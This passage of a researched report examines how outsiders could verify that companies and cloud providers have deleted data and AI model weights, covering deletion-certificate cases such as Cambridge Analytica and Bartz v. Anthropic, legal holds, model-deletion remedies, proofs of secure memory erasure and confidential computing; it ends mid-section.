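Someone with an inventory of models and files could test a provider's certificate of deletion. In the best-known cases of the past decade, the organisations that received certificates or reports of deletion seem mostly to have accepted them without checking. Two of the certificates turned out to be worthless. A former employee exposed one, and a stranger who had bought used hard drives exposed the other.

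In each of the five cases below, one organisation had to rely on another's word that data was gone. That makes them useful evidence, although none involves a cloud provider certifying that it had deleted a customer's weights.

| Case | What had to be deleted | Who certified it | Who checked | What came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | Facebook users' data | The researcher who collected it and the companies he supplied | Nobody until March 2018 | Copies had survived |
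| Morgan Stanley | Customer data on drives from two data centres | A subcontractor, whose documents did not mention destruction | Nobody | Drives went on sale with the data intact |
| Clarifai | About 3 million photos and the models trained on them | Clarifai | No reported check | Nothing so far |
| DeepSeek | Users' prompts sent to a Chinese cloud company | DeepSeek, in a report to South Korea's regulator | The regulator planned follow-up checks | No announced inspection of the cloud company's servers |
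| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Books from two pirate libraries | Anthropic, in writing to the authors' lawyers | The destruction clause gives nobody a right to inspect | No public sign of the certificate by late November 2026 |

### Cambridge Analytica's signed assurances

In 2014, Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, collected data through a Facebook quiz app and passed it to SCL, the parent company of the British political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook later estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people. After *The Guardian* reported the transfer in December 2015, Facebook told the recipients it knew of to delete the data and certify that they had.

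According to written answers Facebook gave the US Senate in 2018, Kogan signed his certificate in June 2016. Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee whose own company had received some of the data, signed his that August. Alexander Nix, who ran Cambridge Analytica, did not sign for SCL until April 2017, 16 months after the newspaper report. Wylie later told *The Observer* that Facebook had only asked him to tick a box on a form and post it back.

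In March 2018, Wylie told the story to the press, and *The New York Times* reported that it had seen some of the raw data. Facebook then hired a forensics firm to examine Cambridge Analytica's systems. The examiners had barely begun when the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, asked them to leave to avoid compromising its investigation. In a statement that the ICO published in 2019, Facebook said it wished it "had done more to investigate claims about Cambridge Analytica in 2015".

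The ICO searched the consultancy's offices under a warrant and seized servers and computers, but still could not establish where all the data had gone. In a letter to a member of Parliament, the ICO (2020) reported that staff had used personal email accounts for work and had sometimes shared data through file-sharing sites. Investigators could not always tell whether the data they found had come from Kogan's app. They also found plans to move data offshore to avoid the regulator, though the company ceased trading before it could carry them out.

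The ICO finally required the people it had contacted to certify that they had deleted the data they held. It had used far stronger powers than Facebook had, but it still had to rely on certificates for copies it could not find itself.

### A certificate nobody read

Morgan Stanley's wealth-management business shut down two data centres in 2016, according to NYU Law's record of the case. It wanted its customers' data gone but was careless in getting rid of it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022) found that the firm had repeatedly hired a moving and storage company with no experience of destroying data to dispose of thousands of drives and servers.

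The data-centre contract called for certificates of destruction and named a specialist that would wipe or degauss the devices and resell them, with 60 to 70 per cent of the proceeds going to Morgan Stanley. According to Resource Recycling, the project covered 4,900 devices, including about 1,000 hard drives in disk arrays, and the movers also took about 8,000 backup tapes from one of the sites.

The moving company, Triple Crown, used the specialist only briefly before switching to AnythingIT, a firm Morgan Stanley had not vetted. E-Scrap News' *Morgan Stanley pays millions more in wake of ITAD mishaps* reports that AnythingIT issued "certificates of indemnification", which stated only that it had taken possession of the devices and accepted the risk of loss. Triple Crown emailed them to Morgan Stanley and called them certificates of destruction. According to the SEC, anyone at Morgan Stanley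 who had read them would have seen that an unvetted company had the drives and was not wiping them.

AnythingIT sold the devices, and some ended up in online auctions with unencrypted personal information still on them, as Lincoln Daily News' *Morgan Stanley to pay $35 million to settle SEC charges* reports. According to the SEC's order, Morgan Stanley found out in October 2017, when an IT consultant in Oklahoma who had bought some of the drives emailed the firm to say that he could read its data. The firm recovered only some of the devices.

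The SEC's penalty for this failure, which a few minutes' reading could have exposed, was $35 million. Resource Recycling (2022) reports that Morgan Stanley had already paid a $60 million fine to the US Treasury Department and agreed to a $68.2 million settlement with customers, which also required it to hire an outside firm to look for the lost devices. The three amounts total $163.2 million.

During a later clean-up at the firm's branch offices, staff discovered that 42 servers were missing simply by comparing their records with the equipment they had collected. The SEC also found that the firm had owned encryption software for such devices but had failed to switch it on for years.

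Because cloud providers use disposal contractors, a verifier should ask for the certificate from the company that wiped or shredded the drives, and compare the serial numbers on it with those in the provider's register.

### Certificates about data held elsewhere

Clarifai, a US facial-recognition company, received nearly three million user photos from the dating site OkCupid in 2014. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that OkCupid also shared location and demographic data, without a formal agreement or limits on its use. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, settled with OkCupid and its owner, Match Group, in March 2026.

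On 7 April 2026, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the OKCupid user photos and data, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*. On 16 April, it told Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office that it had also deleted any models trained on the data and had never shared the data with third parties. Neither report mentions an independent check of either statement.

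The settlement gave the FTC little basis for checking the deletion. It restricts what OkCupid and Match may say about their privacy practices but sets up no continuing compliance programme, and the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. Without a count of the deleted models, an outsider can't compare them with the company's training records. Clarifai has also sold its technology to customers, including the US military, and The Next Web notes that nobody outside the company knows whether any of the models survive in licensed or derived form.

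The two statements may also differ in legal weight. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency on a matter within its authority is a crime, but the same law covers fewer kinds of statements to Congress and may not cover an answer to one member's office. The claim about the models, which are harder to trace than the photos, may therefore carry less legal weight.

DeepSeek's case is closer to a cloud rental. In April 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had sent Korean users' prompts without their consent to Volcano Engine, a Chinese cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek said it had used Volcano's services to improve security and the user interface. It stopped sending the prompts on 10 April, and the commission recommended that it have the prompts already sent destroyed immediately.

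Under Korean law, such a recommendation takes effect as an order if the company accepts it, and the company must then report what it has done. The commission also planned to follow up. But the prompts were on Volcano's servers in China, where Korean officials had no power to search. DeepSeek would have depended on Volcano to tell it that the copies were gone, including any in backups. The commission did not announce any plan to inspect Volcano's servers, so DeepSeek could have passed on a false or mistaken report from Volcano without anyone in Korea being able to tell.

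### Two libraries that surfaced in discovery

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 over its use of pirated books. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order on Fair Use* that Anthropic had downloaded at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis in 2021 and at least two million from Pirate Library Mirror in 2022. Anthropic later agreed to pay the authors and publishers $1.5 billion.

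The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to destroy the original files from both libraries, and all copies that originate from them, within 30 days of final judgment. Anthropic may keep copies it made by scanning books. It must certify the deletion in writing to the lawyers for the authors and publishers. The clause does not specify an erasure technique, require an inventory of copies, let anyone inspect Anthropic's systems or set a penalty. By contrast, if Anthropic is more than 30 days late with an instalment of the settlement payment, it owes interest at nine percentage points above the Treasury bill rate, compounded weekly.

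In *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion*, Andrews quotes the judge's finding that "hundreds of engineers" had access to the central library and that engineers made other copies. An inventory of those copies would have been useful, because a certificate's reliability depends on how thoroughly Anthropic searched for them, and the agreement does not require Anthropic to describe its search.

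The court approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 and entered final judgment. Its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) deals with 54 objections and comments. None of the objections it describes is about how to verify the destruction. One objector asked for Anthropic's AI models to be deleted, but the court rejected this request as beyond the scope of the settlement. The court kept the power to enforce the agreement, so the authors' lawyers could ask it to order better proof if they had reason to doubt a certificate.

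The thirtieth day after the judgment was 19 August 2026. Neither the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) nor the home page of the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website in late November mentions a certificate. Anthropic may have supplied one privately, since the agreement requires the certificate to go to the lawyers, not the court.

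It may also not be due yet. The agreement does not require Anthropic to destroy anything it has a legal duty to preserve, and music publishers are suing the company over downloads from the same sources. In its April *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (2026), the court refused to pause one of those cases indefinitely and said the exchange of evidence should proceed. The order does not mention the library files, but parties to a US lawsuit must normally keep relevant evidence, so Anthropic probably still has to keep at least some of them. On 28 August, nine days after the 30-day period ended, Sony Music Publishing and other publishers filed another *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) over the same two libraries.

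Anthropic no longer controls some of the copies. In September 2025, a court order in *Concord Music v Anthropic Bittorrent* (2025) required the company to give music publishers the text and metadata from both libraries. MLex's *Anthropic says music publishers are pursuing 'Bartz II' in discovery dispute* (2025) reports that Anthropic asked the court to keep the text restricted to the publishers' lawyers. Anthropic cannot delete the lawyers' copies, so its certificate could be accurate while they still existed.

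How the authors' lawyers learned of the libraries matters as much as the certificate. Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. In their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), the lawyers write that Anthropic "vigorously resisted" their discovery requests and revealed the two libraries only shortly before important court filings. This is one side's account, in a document that also defends the settlement those lawyers negotiated. But Bloomberg Government's *Music Publishers Want to Add Download Claim to Anthropic AI Suit* (2025) reports that the music publishers, who were already suing Anthropic separately, also said they learned of the downloads late, from a July 2025 ruling in the authors' case.

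Someone who doesn't know that a dataset exists cannot ask for a certificate that covers it. If, before this disclosure, Anthropic had agreed to delete every pirated dataset the authors knew about and had certified that it had done so, the certificate could have been true while about seven million pirated copies remained.

### When the law forbids deletion

A legal duty to preserve evidence, often called a legal hold, can override a promise to delete. In May 2025, a judge in the copyright case that *The New York Times* and others brought against OpenAI ordered the company to keep all the ChatGPT output data it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered conversations that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise customers or customers whose contracts ruled out any retention.

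Deleted conversations disappeared from users' screens as usual, but OpenAI kept copies in a separate system that it said only a small legal and security team could access. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended in September 2025, though it still had to keep some of what it had already saved.

A later order against Anthropic was narrower. *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a judge in one of the song-lyrics cases required the company to preserve two sets of 250 million randomly selected records, one from before 28 January and one from between then and 24 March. It must also keep records from that period that contain certain relevant terms. Such sampling lets a company delete most of its data while leaving the other side enough to study.

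A legal hold can affect a cloud provider even if nobody has sued the provider. US litigants must preserve evidence they control as well as evidence they physically possess, and a developer usually controls the files in its cloud account. If the developer of the trillion-parameter model is being sued when its cloud rental ends, the developer may have to tell the provider to keep the training data. Anyone relying on the provider's certificate should ask which files a legal hold covers, who has access to them, and when the provider will certify that it has deleted those too.

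However, Edward Lee, a law professor whom Andrews interviewed, warned that creators might find it harder to prove misuse of their work if developers quickly destroyed their datasets. As a compromise, developers could delete the contents but keep a list of the files with their digital fingerprints, so that an investigator could still recognise an exact surviving copy.

### Deleting the model as well

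A regulator that orders a company to delete unlawfully obtained data may also want the models trained on that data deleted. In *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) traces this remedy to the FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, which had by then been out of business for more than a year. The order covered any "information or work product, including any algorithms or equations" that originated even partly from the Facebook data.

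A model still works after its training data has been destroyed, so a company that deletes only the data keeps most of what it gained from breaking the law. If the model does harm, for example by identifying people from photos they never agreed to share, that harm also continues. Requiring companies to delete models may also deter others from breaking the law. This argument is especially strong where the FTC cannot impose a fine, as in the OkCupid case.

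Wilf-Townsend accepts these benefits but argues that the remedy can be grossly disproportionate. He calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because any amount of unlawful data is enough to require deleting the whole model. A novel of 130,000 tokens would be less than a hundred-millionth of the 17-trillion-token training set used for Trinity Large. If the novel had been used without its author's consent, the model would have to be deleted even if the novel had contributed nothing measurable to it. The rule also applies whether or not the developer knew the data was unlawful.

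He worries especially about private lawsuits, in which a claimant with a small grievance could threaten a company's most valuable asset and demand a settlement far larger than the harm. He proposes that courts consider how culpable the defendant was, compare the hardship to each side and to third parties, and ask whether a narrower remedy would be enough. Courts could then order deletion of a face-recognition model built mostly from stolen photos but refuse it for a general model whose training data included a few books that should not have been there. When he wrote, no court had ruled on the remedy.

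His objection is persuasive for large general-purpose models, and problems with verification strengthen it. The more a company would lose from a deletion order, the more it gains by hiding a copy or denying that the data ever went into the model. An order covering every model that used the data "in part" also requires someone to establish which models those are, which is usually possible only with the developer's training records. A narrower order would be easier to check and would give the developer less reason to cheat.

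The FTC has sometimes allowed exceptions to deletion. Andrews reports that Ring, a home-camera company, had to delete face recordings and the work products derived from them unless this was technically infeasible. Such an exception is sensible, but a verifier then also has to assess any claim that deletion was infeasible, which the company is best placed to judge.

The destruction clause in the *Bartz* settlement does not require Anthropic to delete any models. Anthropic instead stated in the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* that it had not used either pirate library to train any "commercially released" large language model. The plaintiffs' lawyers had some means of testing this claim, because the parties had agreed on a procedure for inspecting training data and source code. The claim does not cover models that Anthropic trained but never released.

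### What legal force adds to a certificate

An unnamed "compliance team" can issue a certificate with little effort. If a named engineer must sign under penalty of perjury, they have a personal reason to check first, and a lawyer can question them later. But a false sworn statement is perjury only if the signer knows it is untrue. In the earlier example, the technician who purged drive A without knowing about the backup on drive B could honestly swear that no copy remained.

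A better sworn statement would list the systems the signer searched, the people they asked, and the systems they could not reach. A verifier can test these details, and a careless provider may discover drive B while compiling them.

A verifier with compulsory powers can get evidence from people other than the certificate's signer. In *Bartz*, the authors' lawyers questioned the people who had downloaded the libraries, and also subpoenaed outsiders, including Amazon, Google and the group behind Pirate Library Mirror. In a dispute over a cloud rental, a court could demand records from the shredding contractor, the backup-software company and the firm that sold the provider its drives. The provider cannot easily alter these records, and the supplier's delivery records could reveal drives that the provider's register leaves out.

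This sort of investigation takes a lot of work. By December 2025, the two lead law firms in *Bartz* had spent about 22,500 hours on the whole case, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Few verifiers could spend nearly that long checking deletion at the end of one rental contract, though a targeted request for a dozen records would take far less time.

Penalties deter a provider only in proportion to the chance of getting caught. Suppose a provider sees a one-in-fifty chance that anyone will discover a hidden copy of the weights. If discovery would cost it $163.2 million, the total that Morgan Stanley paid, its expected loss is about $3.3 million. To cancel out a $50 million gain from keeping the weights, the penalty would have to be $2.5 billion. Criminal liability for individuals can change this calculation, because the engineer who makes the copy may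 not share in the gain. Rewarding whistleblowers would raise the chance of discovery, and a former employee revealed the surviving Cambridge Analytica data.

His disclosures also gave the ICO grounds to apply for a search warrant. Courts don't usually let a regulator search a company's premises merely because the company might have kept a copy, and if a provider hides a copy well, there may never be grounds for a warrant.

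## Can a machine prove to an outsider that its memory was overwritten?

A proof of secure erasure tests the machine itself, whereas a certificate is a person's account of what happened to the data. The verifier makes the machine fill its memory with new data and then checks that the new data is there. If the new data fills the whole memory, no old data can remain there, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the provider's logs, its staff or even the software on the machine.

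The verifier must know how much memory the machine has. The new data must also be impossible to compress, and the machine must be unable to recompute it or fetch it from somewhere else when the verifier asks for it. Most of the research deals with recomputing and fetching.

### Filling a sensor with random numbers

Perito and Tsudik introduced the idea in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010). They wanted to erase everything on cheap sensors that might carry malware before installing new software. In their simplest protocol, the verifier sends as many random bits as the sensor can store, and the sensor sends them back once it has received them all. Nobody can compress random bits, so the sensor must have stored every bit to return them all, overwriting everything except the small read-only program that runs the protocol.

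Sending everything back doubles the traffic, so in Perito and Tsudik's second protocol the sensor returns only a short fingerprint of the data. An ordinary hash function (a calculation that turns any input into a short, unpredictable output) would not be safe, because the sensor could calculate the hash as the bits arrived and discard them as it went. They therefore use a fingerprint that depends on a key, and the last bits the verifier sends are the key. The sensor can't start the calculation until the key arrives, so it has to keep everything else until then. On a sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the random bits took about 59 seconds, and computing the fingerprint took another 28 seconds with the fastest of three methods.

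Perito and Tsudik assume that nobody has altered the sensor's hardware, and say that no software-only test could work otherwise. They also assume that the sensor gets no outside help while the protocol runs. If a laptop hidden nearby stored the random bits and computed the fingerprint, the sensor could pass without erasing anything. They suggest jamming the sensor's radio to prevent this.

Neither assumption is safe to make about a cloud provider. The provider owns the hardware and can plug in another drive, and its servers share a fast network with thousands of others.

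### From isolated devices to distant accomplices

The next improvement reduced how much data the verifier has to send. *One-time Computable and Uncomputable Functions* (Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs, 2010) presents hash functions that a machine cannot compute with a given amount of memory but can compute with slightly more. The verifier sends a short random seed, and the machine needs nearly all its memory to compute the hash.

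This reduces traffic but takes more computing time. In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) report that the work grows with the square of the memory size, and the protocol still assumes an isolated device. On a small microcontroller, the protocol erased 8 KB in 1.9 seconds. A GPU with 80 GB has ten million times as much memory, which would mean 100 trillion times as much work. A 2014 protocol by Karvelas and Kiayias needs far less work but guarantees the erasure of only one thirty-second of the memory, so a verifier would learn very little about whether a 1 TB model had been erased.

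Trujillo-Rasua's *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) questioned whether the device had to be isolated. It also pointed out that erasure protects the previous owner's data when a device changes hands, which is closer to what happens when a cloud rental ends. Its protocol timed the device's answers to check that they came from nearby. However, Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, found that a cheating device could use the earlier challenges to work out which parts of its memory no later challenge could reach, and reuse that space.

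Bursuc, Trujillo-Rasua and colleagues then published the first protocols of this kind proven secure without isolating the device. The proof holds even if the device has an accomplice with unlimited memory and computing power, and even if that accomplice prepares the contents of the device's memory between challenges. The accomplice must be too far away to receive a challenge and return the answer before the time limit.

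Their protocols work in two stages. The device first fills its memory, which may take a long time. The verifier then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations, one at a time, and times each reply. In the simplest version, the verifier sends all the random data, as Perito and Tsudik did. Two other versions start from a short seed, which is more practical for large machines because sending enough random data to fill a rack with 500 TB of storage would take nearly three hours over one 400 Gb/s link.

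### Making the missing data slow to rebuild

If the data is generated from a short seed, the device could keep only the seed and regenerate whatever the verifier asks for. The protocol therefore has to make regeneration too slow to finish within the time limit.

Bursuc and colleagues do this with a graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop. Each point has a label, typically 32 bytes long. The device calculates a label by hashing the point's number together with the labels of its "parents", the points whose arrows lead to it. It therefore needs all the parents' labels first, and to calculate those it needs the labels of their own parents.

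A simple chain, in which each label depends only on the one before, would not prove that the memory was overwritten. A cheating device could store every hundredth label, rebuild any of the others with at most 99 hashes, and keep old data in the remaining 99 per cent of its memory.

The protocol uses a "depth-robust" graph to prevent this. Suppose the device should store m labels but has kept only k of them. In a depth-robust graph, at least m − k of the labels that the verifier may ask for lie at the end of a long path of missing labels. The device would have to compute at least γ (gamma) hashes one after another to rebuild any of these. Adding processors does not shorten this sequence, because each hash needs the result of the previous one.

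The verifier also needs an estimate of q, the number of hashes a cheating device could compute before the time limit. If q is larger than γ, the device can discard labels and still pass, but if q is smaller, it cannot rebuild a missing label in time.

The device needs some working space to calculate labels, and a cheater could hide data there. Bursuc and colleagues designed their graphs so that the device can write new labels over old ones, which keeps this space small. In their example, 6 KB of malware hidden in a device with 100 KB of memory has less than a one in a thousand chance of escaping detection after 112 challenges.

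Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven protocols on three microcontrollers, including all three by Bursuc and colleagues, and found that they worked. But they erased only 2 to 8 KB at a time, and the fastest version by Bursuc and colleagues took 7.2 seconds to erase 8 KB using 71 challenges. That guaranteed the erasure of only 90 per cent of the memory, and guaranteeing 99 per cent would take hundreds of challenges. Seven seconds is tolerable for a microcontroller, but the tests are little guide to how the protocols would perform on a server with a billion times as much storage.

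### Amodo Design's experiments

The engineering company Amodo Design tried the method on AI hardware in 2026. Its post *Memory Wipes* describes the work as a step toward checking which AI workloads a data centre has run. The post now contains corrected figures, because the original calculation left out part of the security requirement and underestimated the number of hashes.

The company began with a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, with 2 GB of main memory and an attached solid-state drive. Overwriting all of the memory was difficult because an operating system normally decides where a program's data goes. It may move some of it to disk, or stop a program that takes too much memory. Amodo Design built a minimal version of Linux with the erasure program inside its core. The program overwrote more than 1,900 MB of the main memory and all of the attached drive that a computer can address.

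The company then used a server with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H200 GPU. It first considered covering 130 GiB of main memory with one large graph. The machine would store about 4.4 billion labels but would have to calculate 9.1 trillion, because most are intermediate steps that it later discards. At the measured rate of 40.9 million hashes per second, this would take more than 61 hours.

Splitting the memory into many small graphs made the process much faster. Small graphs need fewer intermediate labels for each stored label, roughly a quarter as many in this case, and the server can work on several graphs at once. The graphs only have to be large enough to keep γ above q. Amodo Design assumed a time limit of one millisecond, which gives a q of 40,900 for the main processor, and chose a γ of 65,536.

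| Item | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory overwritten on the Raspberry Pi | Over 1,900 MB of 2 GB | Measured |
| Hashing speed of the server's processor | 40.9 million per second | Measured |
| q for main memory | 40,900 hashes | Calculated from that speed and an assumed 1 ms limit |
| γ for main memory | 65,536 hashes | Chosen by design |
| Filling a 1 TB drive | About 1 hour 35 minutes | Measured |
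| Wiping the volatile memory of a GB200 tray | 43 minutes | Extrapolated from the H200 server |
| Filling 15 TB of disk in a GB200 system | Over 24 hours | Extrapolated from the 1 TB drive |

A GB200 tray is a server that slides into NVIDIA's AI racks, and its volatile memory loses its contents without power. When Amodo Design published these figures, it had not yet wiped a tray or worked out how long the challenges would take.

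The margin between q and γ is small. A processor that computed this hash 1.6 times as fast as the one tested could compute 65,536 hashes within a millisecond, and the provider chooses its own processors. The verifier could widen the margin by shortening the time limit. Amodo Design considers one millisecond a safe overestimate, since fetching data from memory takes about 100 nanoseconds and data-centre networks add only microseconds. With a limit of 100 microseconds, q would fall to 4,090, and a cheating provider would need hardware 16 times as fast as the tested processor.

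The verifier would need its own equipment inside the data centre to enforce such a short limit. If a regulator sent challenges from another city and allowed ten milliseconds for each reply, q would rise to 409,000 and a γ of 65,536 would be useless. Larger graphs could restore the margin but would require more hashing.

Amodo Design also had to stop the GPU and the main processor from helping each other cheat. It filled each one's memory using a different hash function, chosen to run fastest on that kind of chip.

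The 24-hour figure for disks is probably too pessimistic for good data-centre drives. The drive in the test was advertised as writing at 4,000 MB per second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 GiB and averaged only 160 MiB per second. Writing 15 TB would take less than an hour and a half at the 3,000 MB per second quoted for Micron's large data-centre drive, and writing to several drives at once would be faster still. Calculating the labels might then become the bottleneck, and Amodo Design suggests using the GPU for this.

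An inspector on site could confirm that volatile memory was erased by watching someone cut the power and waiting for the contents to fade. A proof of erasure is more useful if the inspector is elsewhere or the machines have to stay on. Disks keep their contents without power, so the inspector needs the slow overwrite or some other method for them.

### How many challenges are enough?

Suppose a provider has filled most of its storage as instructed but kept old data in a fraction f of it. A random challenge lands on a location with the correct new data with probability 1 − f, so the provider passes n independent challenges with probability (1 − f)^n. The verifier needs about 3/f challenges to have a 95 per cent chance of catching the provider.

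| What the provider hides | Total storage | Challenges for 95% detection | Time at 1 ms each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 14 TB training snapshot | 500 TB | 106 | 0.1 seconds |
| 1 TB of weights | 500 TB | About 1,500 | 1.5 seconds |
| 1 TB of weights | 1 exabyte (a million TB) | About 3 million | 50 minutes |
| A 32-byte encryption key | 500 TB | About 47 trillion | About 1,500 years |

Perito and Tsudik used the same formula to let a sensor check only a sample of its memory. In their example, malware occupies 1 per cent of the memory and the verifier checks 512 blocks. They reported a detection rate of 99.94 per cent, but the formula gives about 99.4 per cent, so the malware is about ten times as likely to escape detection as they reported.

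Three million challenges are manageable, because each answer is only 32 bytes and the verifier can question many machines at once. Working out the correct answers is harder. The verifier can skip any small graph it does not challenge, but calculating one graph with 65,536 stored labels takes roughly 34 million hashes. At the speed Amodo Design measured, 1,500 answers would take about 21 minutes and three million would take about a month. Splitting the work across many computers would reduce the time, and the verifier can start before the wipe begins.

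The last row of the table is a serious problem because a provider that has kept an encrypted copy of the weights elsewhere only needs to hide the 32-byte key. Random challenges will not find something that small, and the key doesn't even have to be in the memory that the verifier checks. Amodo Design hopes to keep the memory it cannot wipe, such as the space for the operating system, below 1 GiB, but that is enough for 33 million keys. A verifier who accepts a proof of erasure therefore needs separate evidence about the keys.

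For the graph method, Bursuc and colleagues prove a formula equivalent to (1 − f)^n, plus a negligible term, only for a cheat that never guesses, meaning one that computes a hash only when it has the correct parent labels and gives only correct answers to challenges. Their guarantee against an unrestricted cheat is much weaker. With 32-byte labels, 130 GiB of memory and a q of 40,900, it does not rule out a cheat that hides old data in up to about 18 per cent of the memory. This may be due to the method of proof rather than a real weakness in the graph method, and Bursuc and colleagues leave proving a stronger guarantee to future work. The first three rows of the table are therefore reasonable estimates for the graph method, but nobody has proved them for every possible cheat.

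### Why everything has to be wiped at once

Suppose the verifier wipes a rack one server at a time. The provider can move the weights to the second server before the first is wiped, then move them back to the first before the second is wiped. Both servers really are wiped and pass the test, but the provider still has the weights.

Amodo Design concludes that the provider has to fill all the storage in the system, both memory and disks, before the challenges begin. The verifier then picks locations at random across all of that storage, and the fill data has to stay in place until the last challenge. If the provider removes some of it to make room for the weights, any later challenge may reveal that it is missing.

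Each device also needs its own seed. Perito and Tsudik show that if several sensors receive the same random data and the same key, a dishonest sensor can listen to an honest sensor's answer and repeat it. In a data centre, if 1,000 drives shared a seed, the provider could fill one and use its answer for the other 999.

Even a perfect wipe covers only the devices the verifier knows about. A provider that declares 500 TB but owns 501 TB can put the weights on the undeclared terabyte and fill the other 500 honestly. The fraction f is then zero, so the provider will pass any number of challenges.

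An undeclared machine could also store part of the fill for a declared one. The time limit is meant to prevent this, but it works much better for a sensor in a field than for a server in a data centre. In one millisecond, a signal can travel through about 100 km of optical fibre and back, and a machine in the next rack could answer within microseconds. To exclude undeclared machines, the verifier would have to disconnect the network or find every machine attached to it.

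A time limit cannot stop a provider from copying the weights before the wipe begins. The provider in the earlier example could fill drive A, answer every challenge correctly and still have the backup on drive B. To detect such copies, the verifier would also need to know what data had left the site.

The proof also doesn't cover a drive's spare flash capacity, because the fill goes only to locations the computer can address. The provider could alter the drive's firmware to hide data there, or to report a smaller capacity than the drive has. Bursuc and colleagues also point out that these protocols do not aim to defeat advanced forensic recovery. They show that the fill now occupies the locations the verifier can challenge, not that a laboratory could recover nothing from the device.

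### Storage that other customers are using

Wiping everything at once is hardest where a provider's storage serves many customers. An exabyte would fill about 4,080 of Micron's 245 TB drives. The provider could overwrite them all in parallel in about 23 hours, but first it would have to move every other customer's data to other storage, which the verifier would then have to account for too.

The provider could wipe just the departing customer's share. On the drive that nine customers share, it could fill the 100 GB that one of them has given up and answer challenges about it. But the weights could be in any free space among the other 800 GB, and the verifier cannot test that space because it doesn't know what it should contain.

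In principle, the other customers' data could serve as part of the fill. If each customer had encrypted its data with a key the provider never held, and had given the verifier fingerprints of every block, the verifier could challenge those blocks along with the newly filled ones. But cloud storage keeps redundant copies, so a cheating provider could delete one replica, put the weights in its place and answer from another. The verifier would need to know about and test every replica. Few customers would agree to take part, since they would gain nothing from somebody else's deletion.

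The method suits a customer that rents a whole cluster. When the customer leaves, the provider could wipe every server, including its local drives, before the next tenant arrives. The servers would hold no other customer's data, and the provider would lose between an hour and a day of rental income if Amodo Design's estimates are right. Any shared storage system attached to the cluster would need a different method. Amodo Design plans to study data centres that keep storage separate from the computing servers, as well as wipes that cover only part of a system. It also lists network switches, which have their own memory, as unfinished work.

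### A proof of deletion across several clouds

*Provable Co-Owned Data Deletion with Zero-Residuals and Verifiability in Multi-Cloud Environment* (Darwish, Markatou and Smaragdakis, 2025) proposes a scheme that works alongside other customers' data. Its example is a hospital that shares patient records with research institutes, each using a different cloud provider. When the records expire, the hospital wants every provider to delete them and prove it.

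The hospital divides its data into fixed-size blocks, perhaps 256 MB each, and encrypts them. Each provider arranges the hashes of its blocks in a Merkle tree, a structure that combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. Changing any block changes the root. The tree has a fixed number of places and its entries are in order, so a provider can show that entry 20 is missing by showing that entries 17 and 23 are adjacent.

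To delete a block, the provider overwrites it by disguising the data, reversing the order of the bits and moving the pieces around. It then calculates a new root and proves that the tree contains the new block and no longer contains the old one. Another hash combines the roots from all the providers, so the hospital can check that they agree.

These proofs cover only the tree, not the disk, so a provider could copy the encrypted blocks to another drive, update the tree correctly and pass every check. The scheme limits how many blocks the tree can hold, but not how much storage the provider has. Perito and Tsudik's method at least forces the old data out of the memory under test.

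Darwish and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They accept that the file system or a drive's firmware may write the new data elsewhere and leave the old block in place, and that somebody could make copies outside the protocol. They argue that because the data is encrypted, leftover blocks and copies are useless without a key held in a hardware security module. The protection against hidden copies therefore comes from destroying the key, and overwriting adds little against a provider that cheats.

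The scheme allows for cloud providers that may keep data or forge proofs, which makes it more realistic than a plan that relies on honest logs. But it still requires trust in the data's owner and in the makers of the security modules and the secure enclaves (protected areas of a processor where the research institutes work on the data). It also assumes that the institutes' providers do not collude with one another. It treats the institutes as "trusted-but-forgetful", meaning they may neglect to delete a local copy but will not keep one on purpose.

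Like other forms of cryptographic erase, the scheme suits archived checkpoints and datasets better than models in use. Training and serving require readable weights, which would have to stay inside protected hardware.

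## Can the provider be kept from ever holding a readable copy?

A provider that has only ever had encrypted weights has nothing readable to delete. This approach works for archived checkpoints, but a processor that trains or serves a model needs the unencrypted weights. Methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet practical for large models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic.

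Confidential computing is the practical alternative. The weights reach the provider encrypted, and the machine decrypts them only inside an enclave, an isolated area that the provider should not be able to read. The customer releases the key only after attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed statement of which software is running in the enclave.

### From encrypted upload to shutdown

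Suppose the developer of the trillion-parameter model wants to serve it from a rented machine with eight GPUs. The developer encrypts the weights with a media key on its own premises, wraps that key with a key-encryption key held in its own key server, and uploads the ciphertext.

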